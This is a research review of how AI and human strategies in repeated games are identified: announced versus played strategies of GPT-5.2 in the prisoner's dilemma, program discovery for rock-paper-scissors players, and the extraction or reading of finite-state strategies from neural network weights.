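An announced strategy is easier to check than a general explanation, because it specifies a move. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 180 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some could not chat with it, some could chat before the first round of each game, and some before every round. Another 54 people played each other with chat before every round. Each person played seven games, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue.

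A program searched each player's messages for phrases that identify a strategy, such as a promise to copy the other player or to punish a defection forever. It agreed with human coders 87% of the time on messages not used to develop it. The table shows the percentage of chats in which a player stated each strategy.

| | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | No identifiable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, chat before first round | 51 | 17 | 2 |
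| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 51 | 2 | 20 |
| People to GPT-5.2, chat before first round | 4 | 4 | 79 |
| People to GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| People to people, chat before every round | 0 | 0 | 97 |

People may have had strategies that they did not state. SFEM attributed tit-for-tat to 40% of the people who played each other, though none of them had stated it. People's statements therefore could not replace estimates from their moves.

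GPT-5.2 mostly played as it said it would. With chat before every round, it announced tit-for-tat 436 times, and its next move was consistent with tit-for-tat in 390 cases (89%). With chat before the first round only, 96% of the moves that followed a tit-for-tat announcement were consistent with it. The 96% figure covers every round of the game and includes the few announcements made by people.

Most of those moves were easy to get right, because only about 16% of rounds in both chat treatments came after a defection and could distinguish tit-for-tat from the other cooperative strategies. The best evidence that GPT-5.2 plays tit-for-tat comes from the treatment without chat, where people defected far more and 47% of rounds came after a defection. Tit-for-tat, the rule the model most often announced in chat, also best described its moves in this treatment, with an SFEM share of 90% and σ at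 0.97.

GPT-5.2's threats look less reliable. With chat before every round, players threatened punishment 108 times after the other player had defected in the previous round, and they then defected in only half of those cases. At least 94 of the 108 threats must have been GPT-5.2's, because people made only 14 threats in this treatment, while the model made 544. The frequent bluffing that Anwar and Georgalos report among participants therefore seems to be mostly the model's.

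The threats were not necessarily bluffs either. GPT-5.2 made them after the defection, during the chat before the next round. If it offered to return to cooperation and threatened to punish another defection, cooperating in the next round was consistent with its message. Distinguishing a broken threat from a second chance would require checking what the model did after the next defection.

### Knowing the opponent and acting on it

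A model can also describe its situation correctly and still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in repeated two-action games with randomly drawn payoffs. The opponent chose between the actions with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from past rounds. They asked the model for its estimate of these probabilities and used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the true probabilities from the numbers inside the model.

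The probe was more accurate than the model's stated estimate, as it was in four of the five comparisons across three kinds of game. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of the repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The models also did not make full use of their stated estimates, partly because they favored the letter A. They usually chose the best action when it was labeled A, but did so much less reliably when it was labeled B.

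These results concern beliefs about opponents, not statements of the model's own strategy, and the models had to answer with a single letter. A model that reasons first may do better. The gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. The probe shows that the information was present inside the model, but not that the model used it. When the researchers pushed the internal numbers towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance.

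A model's sensible account of its opponent is not enough to predict the model's move. An announcement of the model's own rule is more useful because researchers can test it in states that ordinary play seldom reaches. If GPT-5.2 announced tit-for-tat and then copied its partner through a series of planned defections, the announcement would have correctly predicted its moves before anyone saw them.

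Such a match would still not show how the model chooses its moves. GPT-5.2 sees the earlier chat when it picks a move, so it could be following its own message, or it could have played the same way without one. Researchers could test this by editing the message before the model moves, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans of pricing agents. For example, they could replace a promise to copy the partner with a promise to punish for ever. If the model then never cooperated again after a defection, the message would be helping to determine its moves. If it kept copying the partner, tit-for-tat would describe its moves better than the edited message would.

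## Rock-paper-scissors: discovering a rule instead of choosing one from a list

A candidate set can only contain rules somebody has already thought of. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the rules instead, as short programs that predict a player's next move. They kept the programs that predicted well and had the model revise them repeatedly. This produced one readable program for people and one for each of four language models. They then compared the five programs.

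### Fifteen opponents with a pattern

The game was 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the same opponent. A win earned 3 points, a tie earned nothing, and a loss cost 1 point. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3, regardless of earlier rounds. Nobody can exploit a player who does this, but that player wins only a third of the rounds on average against any opponent. To win more often, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

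The opponents were 15 simple programs, or bots, from a 2024 study of human players by Brockbank and Vul. Seven follow a fixed rule with 90% probability in each round. The other eight count patterns in the player's moves, predict the next move and always play the move that beats it. In the table, a step forward means going from rock to paper, paper to scissors, or scissors to rock.

| Bot | Rule |
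|---|---|
| 1 | Steps forward from its own last move |
| 4 | Copies the player's last move |
| 5 and 6 | Stay, step forward or step back, depending on whether they won, lost or tied |
| 7 | Does the same, but also depending on its own previous step |
| 8 | Predicts from how often the player stays, steps forward or steps back |
| 14 | Predicts from the player's last two moves |
| 15 | Predicts from the last outcome and the player's previous step |

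The human data consist of 129,087 choices by 411 people. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues collected matching data from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games against every bot and made 90,000 choices in total.

People and the language models played under slightly different conditions. After each round, people saw only that round's moves and result, so they had to remember the earlier ones, while the models received a list of all earlier rounds with every prompt. But people knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, which the models were not told.

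The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The difference was especially large against bots 5 and 6, where people did little better than chance. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect it could not use a long history.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues set aside half of the games and ran the search on the other half, using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool that evolves computer programs:

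1. The search starts from a program that gives all three moves the same probability.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a program, some other programs from earlier in the search and their scores. It proposes changes to the code.
3. The new program can have up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. An optimization procedure finds the values that make the recorded moves most likely.
4. The program receives a score for prediction. To calculate it, the computer fits the numbers on one half of the search games, scores the program on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages.
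5. The program receives a second score for the complexity of its code.
6. Programs that do well on these two scores become the starting points for further changes.

The prediction score is the geometric average of the probabilities the program gave to the moves the player made, which penalizes confident mistakes. If the program gave two of those moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it scores the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.4. A program that treats all three moves as equally likely scores 1/3.

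The complexity score is called Halstead effort. It depends on the operators in the code, such as + and =, and the operands, which are the names and numbers they act on. If N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different ones, then

effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

The line "value = value + rate × error" has three operators, all distinct, and four operands, three of them distinct. Its effort is 1.5 × 4/3 × 7 × log₂ 6, or about 36. The formula favors short, repetitive code, but it doesn't measure whether the code makes sense as an account of how somebody plays.

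The search produces a range of programs, from simple ones that predict poorly to complicated ones that predict well. For each player, Wang and colleagues found the best prediction score on the games they had set aside, then chose the simplest program that came within 0.005 of it.

### Three comparisons

Random equilibrium play is the easiest of the three baselines to beat, and every method beat it by a wide margin.

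The second baseline comes from behavioural game theory, which builds mathematical models of how people depart from equilibrium. Experience-weighted attraction, a model from 1999, gives each move a score called its attraction. The attraction rises when the move earns points and, to a lesser extent, when it would have earned points had the player chosen it. The player tends to choose moves with high attractions. Wang and colleagues extended the model to keep separate attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds, and to forecast the opponent's next move in the same way.

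The third baseline is a recurrent neural network, which can pick up almost any pattern in a sequence but whose weights do not form a rule that a person can read. (With small networks, researchers can sometimes recover such a rule afterwards.)

The discovered programs predicted all five players better than the behavioural model did. They did about as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in the training games that did not recur in others.

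The win over the behavioural model is less impressive than it looks. Two rounds have 81 possible histories, so in a game of 300 rounds each history comes up fewer than four times on average, which gives the model little data to learn from. Wang and colleagues also made the extension themselves, so its score does not show how well a specialist could have done by hand.

### The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro

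Both programs combine a table of values, which they update much as a Q-learning program does, with an opponent model, which tracks what the opponent tends to play. The table has 27 entries, one for each combination of the player's next move, the player's previous move and the opponent's move.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent model | How often the opponent has recently played each move | How often each move follows the opponent's previous one |
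| Values that change after a round | Only that of the move played | Those of all three moves |
| Learning rate depends on | Whether the result was better or worse than expected | Whether the player won |
| Other features | Repeating a move; less consistent choices after a surprise | Repeating a move; playing what beats one's own or the opponent's last move |

Bot 1 shows why the opponent model matters. It keeps stepping forward through the cycle of rock, paper, scissors, so it plays each move about a third of the time, and its overall frequencies are almost useless for predicting its next move. Counting how often each move follows another soon shows that Bot 1 usually plays paper after rock, so the player should choose scissors after Bot 1 plays rock.

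GPT-5.1's program uses the opponent's last two moves, while GPT OSS 120B's uses only overall frequencies, like the human program. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the stronger LLMs win more because they maintain more complex models of their opponents.

But this does not explain the models' success against bots 5 and 6. These bots' next move depends on whether they just won, lost or tied, and Gemini's opponent model does not use the outcome. At best, it can learn what the bot does while the bot keeps losing. The table of values can represent the whole rule, because the two players' last moves determine the outcome.

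Gemini's table also learns faster. If the player chooses rock and loses to paper, the human program lowers only the value of rock in that situation. The Gemini program also adjusts the values of scissors, which would have won, and paper, which would have tied. These extra updates may account for as much of Gemini's advantage as the larger opponent model. Removing one feature at a time and refitting the program would show how much each contributes.

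Readers need the fitted numbers to understand even a readable program. For instance, the number that controls repetition can be positive or negative, so the same line of code can describe a player who tends to repeat moves or one who avoids repeating them.

### Trying one player's program on another

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each program predicted the other players, after fitting its adjustable numbers to the new player's moves. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro:

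| Program discovered for | Score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves | Opponent model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | Opponent's last move |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.506 | Opponent's last two moves |
| People | 0.476 | Overall frequencies |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 | Overall frequencies |
| *Random play* | *0.333* | *None* |

The human program predicted every language model significantly worse than the model's own program did, and the language models' programs were worse than the human program at predicting people. These results are better evidence that people and language models play differently than differences in the programs' code are, because two programs can look different and predict equally well. Flash's program includes a tendency to switch moves that Pro's lacks, and GPT-5.1's has a larger opponent model, yet all three predict Pro's moves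 almost equally well. On GPT-5.1's moves, however, their predictive performance differed by up to 0.017.

### How much is there left to predict?

A score of 0.507 is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the player is. If Gemini sometimes picks between two moves at random, no program can predict those choices reliably. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that a 55% success rate would be excellent for predicting whether a stock will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth.

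To deal with this problem, they proposed completeness, the measure that Heller and Tubul later used for the prisoner's dilemma. The published version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), defines it as the share of the predictable variation that a model captures. The general formula is

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest achievable error)

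The naive rule might be to guess at random, and the lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information. In the 2019 version, a leading model of how people value lotteries was 95% complete despite large errors, because the lottery's features couldn't predict most of the remaining variation. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete, so better rules could still greatly improve predictions.

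Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that records the best prediction for every possible situation. Heller and Tubul could do something similar because they considered only four situations and the opening move. In rock-paper-scissors, each round has nine possible outcomes, so a table covering the last two rounds needs 81 rows. A language model's 90,000 choices would give each row over 1,000 choices on average. Covering the last five rounds would take 59,049 rows, with an average of between one and two choices per row. The discovered programs use information from the whole game, so no usable table could cover all the information they use.

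The neural network cannot serve as the upper limit either, because the discovered programs predicted three of the players better than it did and would score above 100% on them.

The published scores give a rough upper bound on the share of the possible improvement that each program captures. If 0.507 were the best achievable score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, the human program would capture (0.476 − 0.333)/(0.507 − 0.333), or 82%, and GPT OSS 120B's program would capture 40%. Measuring error by the logarithm of the score instead gives about 85% and 45%. A better program may exist, in which case the true percentages are lower.

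Choosing a simpler, more readable program loses little predictive performance compared with the best program the search found. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chosen program scores within 0.005 of that best program, so by the same calculation it keeps at least 97% of the best program's improvement over random play. The gap between the chosen program and the best possible prediction is unknown.

High completeness is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any behaviour. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) therefore proposed also measuring restrictiveness, by checking how closely a model can fit arbitrary behaviour. The human program might predict Gemini fairly well, at 82%, because Gemini plays somewhat like people, or because ten adjustable numbers let the program imitate many kinds of player. Fitting the program to a range of made-up players would help to distinguish these explanations.

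*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds that the original completeness measure scores only the best-fitting version of a theory. It proposes a measure that also counts the theory's other predictions, so a theory scores lower if many of them are far from the best-fitting one.

### A good prediction is not a mechanism

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, and "do not claim that the programs are ground-truth mechanistic models." Good predictions support these hypotheses but do not prove them. The DeepLearning.AI article goes further and assumes that a program which predicts a player accurately works in a functionally similar way.

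The way the language models played is a reason for caution. Each move came from a separate query containing the full history, and the model kept nothing else between rounds. But Gemini's program stores a table of 27 values and updates them after every round. Gemini cannot have been maintaining this table during the game, though it might have worked out something equivalent from the history each time.

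Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded games, had each program choose a move in every round, and calculated how often those moves would have won. The win rates were close to the players' own, especially against the seven bots with fixed rules. But the programs always chose their next move based on the real player's history, so their mistakes could not accumulate. Letting them play whole games against the bots would be a harder test.

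In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that automated searches can produce different programs with indistinguishable behaviour. For human players, they suggest requiring a program to predict brain recordings as well as choices.

Another useful check is to run the search on players whose rules are known. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) tests AUTO-PSYCH, a system that searches for psychological models, in this way. The researchers generated data from a known model and left that model out of the search's starting set. The best model the search found was consistently closer to the known model than the best starting model was. In one domain, the search also recovered models designed to be very unlike human psychology.

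Wang and colleagues already have the data for a similar test, since every game also records the moves of a bot with a known rule. If the search recovered the bots' rules from their moves, its results for people and language models would be more credible.

### Working without a fixed list

Discovered programs are harder to compare across studies than results from a shared candidate set, where a 40% share for tit-for-tat means the same thing in each study. Xie, Yu and colleagues, in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, ran a different search on 500 sequences of 50 rounds of human rock-paper-scissors play. In their best rule, players tend to repeat recent moves, avoid using one move too often, and favour moves that have recently won.

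This rule correctly predicted 44% of moves, compared with 33% for random play, but it doesn't involve predicting what the opponent will do. Xie and colleagues also tested fictitious play, an older model in which players predict the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move, then choose the best reply. This model predicted moves no better than chance. However, Wang and colleagues' program for modeling human play does track how often the opponent makes each move.

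The players may have behaved differently because their opponents did, or the two searches may simply have found different descriptions. Running both programs on both sets of data would be a first step towards finding out which.

A fixed list chosen before researchers see the data also limits how far they can adjust their explanation to fit the results. A search tries many programs, so some will fit by luck. Testing on separate games guards against much of this, but Wang and colleagues also used those games to choose the final programs, so the scores are probably a little too high.

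A program with access to the whole record can "predict" a move by using later ones. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, test for this by altering the later data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. They also remove parameters that duplicate one another or hardly vary between people. Wang and colleagues' programs receive one round at a time, so they cannot use later moves, but their parameters could still overlap.

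A search without a list also relies on assumptions. Jagadish and colleagues note that language models bring biases from their training data to the programs they write. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on theories of human behaviour, but in their published prompt they cast Gemini 2.5 Flash as an expert in behavioural game theory and ask it for models of human behaviour.

The researchers found that nearly all the best programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro used Q-learning, and that most of the well-fitting ones used an opponent model. They took this as a sign that both are important. But a single language model wrote all the programs, often by revising earlier ones, so the similarities among them are weaker evidence than similar results from independent researchers would be.

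Researchers can still test a discovered program properly if they stop changing it before they collect new data. Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by multiplying the payoffs by ten, which in theory should make no difference. The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash's program fell from 0.491 to 0.462. That drop is 18% of the program's improvement over random play, though they call it relatively minor. A stricter test would also keep the fitted numbers fixed and have the program predict play against a bot not used in the search.

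## Small neural networks: recovering the whole strategy

A program that predicts an agent's moves well may still differ from the agent in situations the recorded games never reached. When the agent is a small neural network, researchers can sometimes recover its whole strategy exactly, as a finite-state machine.

### Strategies as machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. Whichever state it is in, it moves to the first if the opponent cooperates and to the second if the opponent defects. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it needs a third state to remember a single defection:

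| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

The machine doesn't have to record its own moves, because they follow from the opponent's. Every deterministic memory-one strategy therefore needs at most two states. Grim trigger is tit-for-tat except that it never leaves the second state. Win-stay-lose-shift changes state whenever the opponent defects, so unless it makes a mistake, it cooperates exactly when the opponent has defected an even number of times.

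Many machines can play the same strategy, but only one of them is the smallest, apart from how its states are numbered. Two researchers who both recover the smallest machine will therefore get the same answer, whereas searching for programs may give them different ones.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest machine using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the action after a particular history. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is right and, if it is wrong, returns a counterexample, a history after which the machine gives the wrong action.

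Suppose a network plays tit-for-two-tats, and write each history as the opponent's moves:

1. The learner asks for the opening action and for the action after C and after D. All three are C, so it proposes a one-state machine that always cooperates.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample DD, after which the network defects.
3. The learner now also checks what the network does if the opponent defects once more. From the start, one more defection still leads to cooperation. After D, it leads to defection, so these must be two different states.
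4. After DD the network defects at once, which makes a third state. Every other history that the learner tries behaves like one of these three, and it proposes the correct machine.

This takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. Membership queries are easy to answer for a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory as it reads each move, because anyone can run it on a history. Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network's memory is a list of continuous numbers and there may be no small machine that matches it. For two machines with n and m states, a finite check is enough, because if they differ at all, they differ on some history of at most n + m − 2 moves.

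*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gives a way to approximate the equivalence query. The paper's networks sorted sequences of symbols into valid and invalid ones, which is mathematically the same as choosing between C and D. The method builds a second machine by treating similar memory values as a single state. If this machine and the one from L* disagree about a sequence, running the network shows which is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits a group of memory values that should not have been treated as one state. Even if the two machines agree, the network could still differ from both.

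In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated machines, the method recovered the exact machine the network had learned to imitate. It did much worse on a network trained to recognize email addresses. That network had made no errors on its training or test data, but the method soon found that it accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state machine that did little better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe this network.

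L* also can't tolerate noise. An agent that responds to the same history differently on different occasions, as language models often do, would give it contradictory evidence.

Taiji and Ikegami, in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, had earlier looked at the memory values directly. They trained a small recurrent network to predict an opponent's moves. When the opponent played tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats, the network's memory values fell into a few clusters that matched the states of the machine. When two players that learned this way played each other, the clusters mostly disappeared, and a simple pattern returned only once both always defected.

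### Reading the machine from the weights

In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested whether a language model could recover the machine without running the network. Each network had 32 memory units and 1,218 weights. Its only inputs were the opponent's last action and a signal marking the first round.

Crayton made the networks in three ways. Some came from a program that translates a machine into weights in a regular pattern. In others, Crayton shuffled, rescaled and padded the units to hide the pattern without changing the behaviour. The rest learned to imitate a machine from examples of its play. Crayton gave the weights to DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open language model, which had to state the machine in one reply without tools.

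Crayton compared each answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. In 62 of 66 replies, the model's machine matched the network on every sequence, and in 61 of those it was identical to the original machine, except possibly for how the states were numbered. The worst failure was a machine with 36 states when two would have been enough. Hiding the pattern made no measurable difference. On the six machines that appeared in all three versions, the model succeeded in 16 of 18 replies with the regular weights and in all 18 with each of the other two versions.

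The success on trained networks covers a narrow case. Crayton trained each network to copy a small, known machine and kept only the networks that copied it exactly, which excluded the two largest machines. A network trained by playing for reward may not match any small machine, and nobody can tell in advance whether it does.

For comparison, Crayton ran a search that used only the network's behaviour. Given the number of states, the search adjusted a machine until it fitted the network's actions after a limited number of histories, or probes. It recovered five of eight machines with 16 probes, six with 64 and all eight with 256. Crayton calls this a floor because L* is a stronger method, but did not run L*.

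The language model used the network's weights and no probes. But anyone who has the weights can also run the network as often as they like, so L* is probably the more practical tool for networks this small. The language model's success is more interesting as evidence that it can work out a network's behavior from the weights alone.

### Why a name is a weaker test

In another task, Crayton asked the model for the network's action after each of 15 histories, which were the empty history and every sequence of one to three opponent moves. The model got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. In the other two, it gave the correct list shifted by one position. It could also name the strategy, and did so correctly in 30 of the 36 replies.

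Naming a strategy correctly by luck is much easier than guessing all 15 of its actions. Half of the replies were about networks that had no familiar name, either because they played random machines or because Crayton had shuffled their weights, so a model that always answered "none of these" would have scored 18 out of 36. Tossing a coin for each of the 15 actions would get them all right about once in 33,000 attempts.

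The model sometimes described what the network did instead of naming a standard strategy. This counted as a miss, even though the description could be correct.

Fifteen actions do not fully determine a strategy. A player that defects only after four defections in a row would cooperate after all 15 histories, as Always Cooperate does. The comparison over ten moves would distinguish the two.

### Games in which no named strategy is best

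Even a method that identifies strategies perfectly can't name a strategy that has no name, and good players often have no reason to use a named one. Suppose two players are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. After each round, the game has a 90% chance of continuing. There is a 40% chance that the opponent always cooperates; otherwise, it plays tit-for-tat.

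The best plan is to defect once, cooperate once, and then look at the opponent's second move. If the opponent cooperated on that move, it always cooperates, and the player should defect from then on. If it defected, it plays tit-for-tat, and the player should cooperate from then on. This four-state machine earns 3.69 points a round on average. Tit-for-tat earns 3.00, and alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 3.20, the most that any of the eight familiar strategies in Crayton's study would earn here.

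If the labels came from a fixed list, this player would probably get a different one against each opponent, like the adaptive agents that Weis and colleagues trained, although each label would be wrong about only one move.

Crayton gave the language model 20 games of this general kind, with various payoffs and mixtures of opponents, and asked it for an optimal strategy. In 17 of them, none of the eight familiar strategies was optimal. Crayton measured the shortfall on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the best a player can do by always taking the same action. The best familiar strategy had a median shortfall of 0.615, so it typically captured less than 40% of what a player could gain by adapting. (Alternating in the example above has a shortfall of 0.71.) The 17 in 20 is a poor estimate of how common such games are elsewhere, because Crayton included only games in which a player can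 gain by adapting.

The language model found an optimal strategy in all 20 games when it could answer with a machine, so it can't have been relying on remembered strategies. When it had to write the network's weights, it succeeded in 18 games if it could list only the nonzero weights and in 13 if it had to write out all 1,218. Evidently, it could find the strategy more reliably than it could write it as a network.

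### Finding a fault and fixing it

The same model was poor at repairing networks. Crayton altered six optimal networks so that each chose the wrong action in one state. Changing two weights would restore the original network. The model received the weights and a description of the opponents, and replied three times for each network. It made the network optimal again in 4 of 18 replies and correctly identified the first wrong move in 5, but did both in only 2.

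The typical reply changed one weight instead of two. Crayton suspected that the prompt's phrase "changed in one output" had encouraged this, and reworded it. The typical reply then changed two weights, but only 2 of 18 repairs worked, because the model also had to choose the right values.

The sample is small, but the result contrasts sharply with the reading results. To make a repair, the model has to work out the best strategy, compare it with what the network does, and turn the difference into numbers. Since the model was good at stating machines, it might work better to have it correct the machine and let a program produce the weights.

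### Trained players that won tournaments

Some strong players have strategies that anyone can inspect in full but that are still hard to explain. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) trained players of several designs against a large collection of existing strategies. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained players took the top eleven places. They won on total points, mostly by cooperating rather than by outscoring each opponent. Even the one that won the most matches never won more than 60 of its 175.

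| Player | Form of the rule | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 64 entries, using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | 2.955 |
| Large machine | 16 states, two of them unused | 2.952 |
| Neural network | Five intermediate units | 2.912 |
| Small machine | Four states | 2.910 |
| One round of memory | Four probabilities | 2.901 |
| Best player designed by hand | A program that models its opponent | 2.857 |

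The large machine needs no extraction, but a reader still has to follow 28 arrows between its 14 states. The one-round player is easy to describe. It always cooperates after CC, cooperates about half the time after CD and 12% of the time after DD, and never cooperates after DC. It therefore forgives about half of its opponent's lone defections, but keeps defecting if the opponent cooperated while it defected. This readable rule scored less than 2% below the winner.

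When Harper and colleagues trained a deterministic table with one round of memory, the result was grim trigger. They could describe the best players only partially, as never defecting first and quickly learning to retaliate. Tit-for-tat also fits that description, but it did not reach the top 15.

### What is known about larger networks

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of larger game-playing networks, with 17,253 weights each, and asked which game each had learned. It named all four games correctly. But someone who knows that a network plays Breakout still knows very little about how it plays.

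The games were also easy to recognize. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that the inputs were grid squares with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code can map the squares with the largest weights, and for Breakout the map shows the paddle along the bottom row. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) counts this experiment among the weaker evidence because it consists of only four correct answers.

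*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) ran similar tests with more attempts, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, partly by remembering where each game stores the position of the ball or player. In another test, Kundu gave networks for four simple control tasks the same number of inputs and outputs. Claude answered "LunarLander", a spacecraft-landing task, in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because the network had the shape this task requires.

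Repairs of larger networks have gone better than Crayton's, but they did not require recovering the network's strategy. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network that failed to drive a car over a ramp and a recording of a failed attempt. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu found that Claude's repairs on two other tasks worked by adding a textbook controller that overrode what the network had learned.

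Networks that language models write from scratch are a poor guide to trained ones, whose weights are rarely as simple. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found that when the models could design their own networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. In 2024, an automatic method by Eric Michaud and colleagues for extracting programs from small trained recurrent networks solved 32 of 62 test tasks. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics that took part in the work, describes larger networks as the next challenge.

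A partial reading of a larger network can still be useful. Before repairing a LunarLander network with 4,996 weights, Claude explained in all five attempts that the network kept the lander's vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to its height, so the lander hovered and never landed. Claude had also seen a recording of one flight, so the explanation didn't come from the weights alone. Kundu checked the explanation by measuring the network's preference for firing the main engine, which changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed but only 2.0 for each unit of height.

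## Agents in games with many states

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single move shows whether a player cooperated. An agent that walks around a map takes steps and turns, none of which means "cooperate" by itself, so researchers have to decide what behavior counts as cooperation before they can classify the agent. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this that researchers still use.

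### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents in two games on a grid. An agent sees the squares around it as a small colour image and picks one of eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back. Hitting the other player twice with a beam removes that player from the map for a fixed time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the number of steps in which both players were on the map.

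In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The measure here is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. It is 0 if the wolves always capture together and 1 if they always capture alone.

### From a measurement to a label

Both measures are continuous, so Leibo and colleagues defined the labels with two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold is cooperative, one above the upper is defecting, and one in between has no label. With thresholds of 1% and 5%, for example, a Gathering player that fires in 3% of steps would have no label. This approach is more cautious than that of the classifiers that had to give every language model's game one of four names, even when none matched.

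The choice of threshold can decide the label even in a game with two actions. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) compares three definitions of a cooperative outcome in the prisoner's dilemma:

- mutual defection takes up less than 50% of the time
- mutual cooperation takes up at least 50% of the time
- mutual cooperation takes up more than half the time that it would if both players used win-stay-lose-shift

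Two tit-for-tat players who take turns defecting never defect together, so they are cooperative by the mutual-defection definition and uncooperative by the other two. Suppose instead that both players cooperate in 45% of rounds and both defect in the other 55%. If exploration would limit a win-stay-lose-shift pair to 80% mutual cooperation, these players are cooperative only by comparison with win-stay-lose-shift, where the threshold is 40%. The right definition depends on what the label is for. For example, counting mutual defection makes sense for someone who wants to predict whether it will dominate.

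### Estimating the payoffs between the groups

Once there is a group of cooperative policies and a group of defecting ones, researchers can find out what they earn against each other. Leibo and colleagues drew policies from the groups, had them play an episode, recorded the rewards, and repeated this until the averages settled. The result is a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, with four average payoffs:

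| | Other player's policy is cooperative | Other player's policy is defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Player's policy is cooperative** | R | S |
| **Player's policy is defecting** | T | P |

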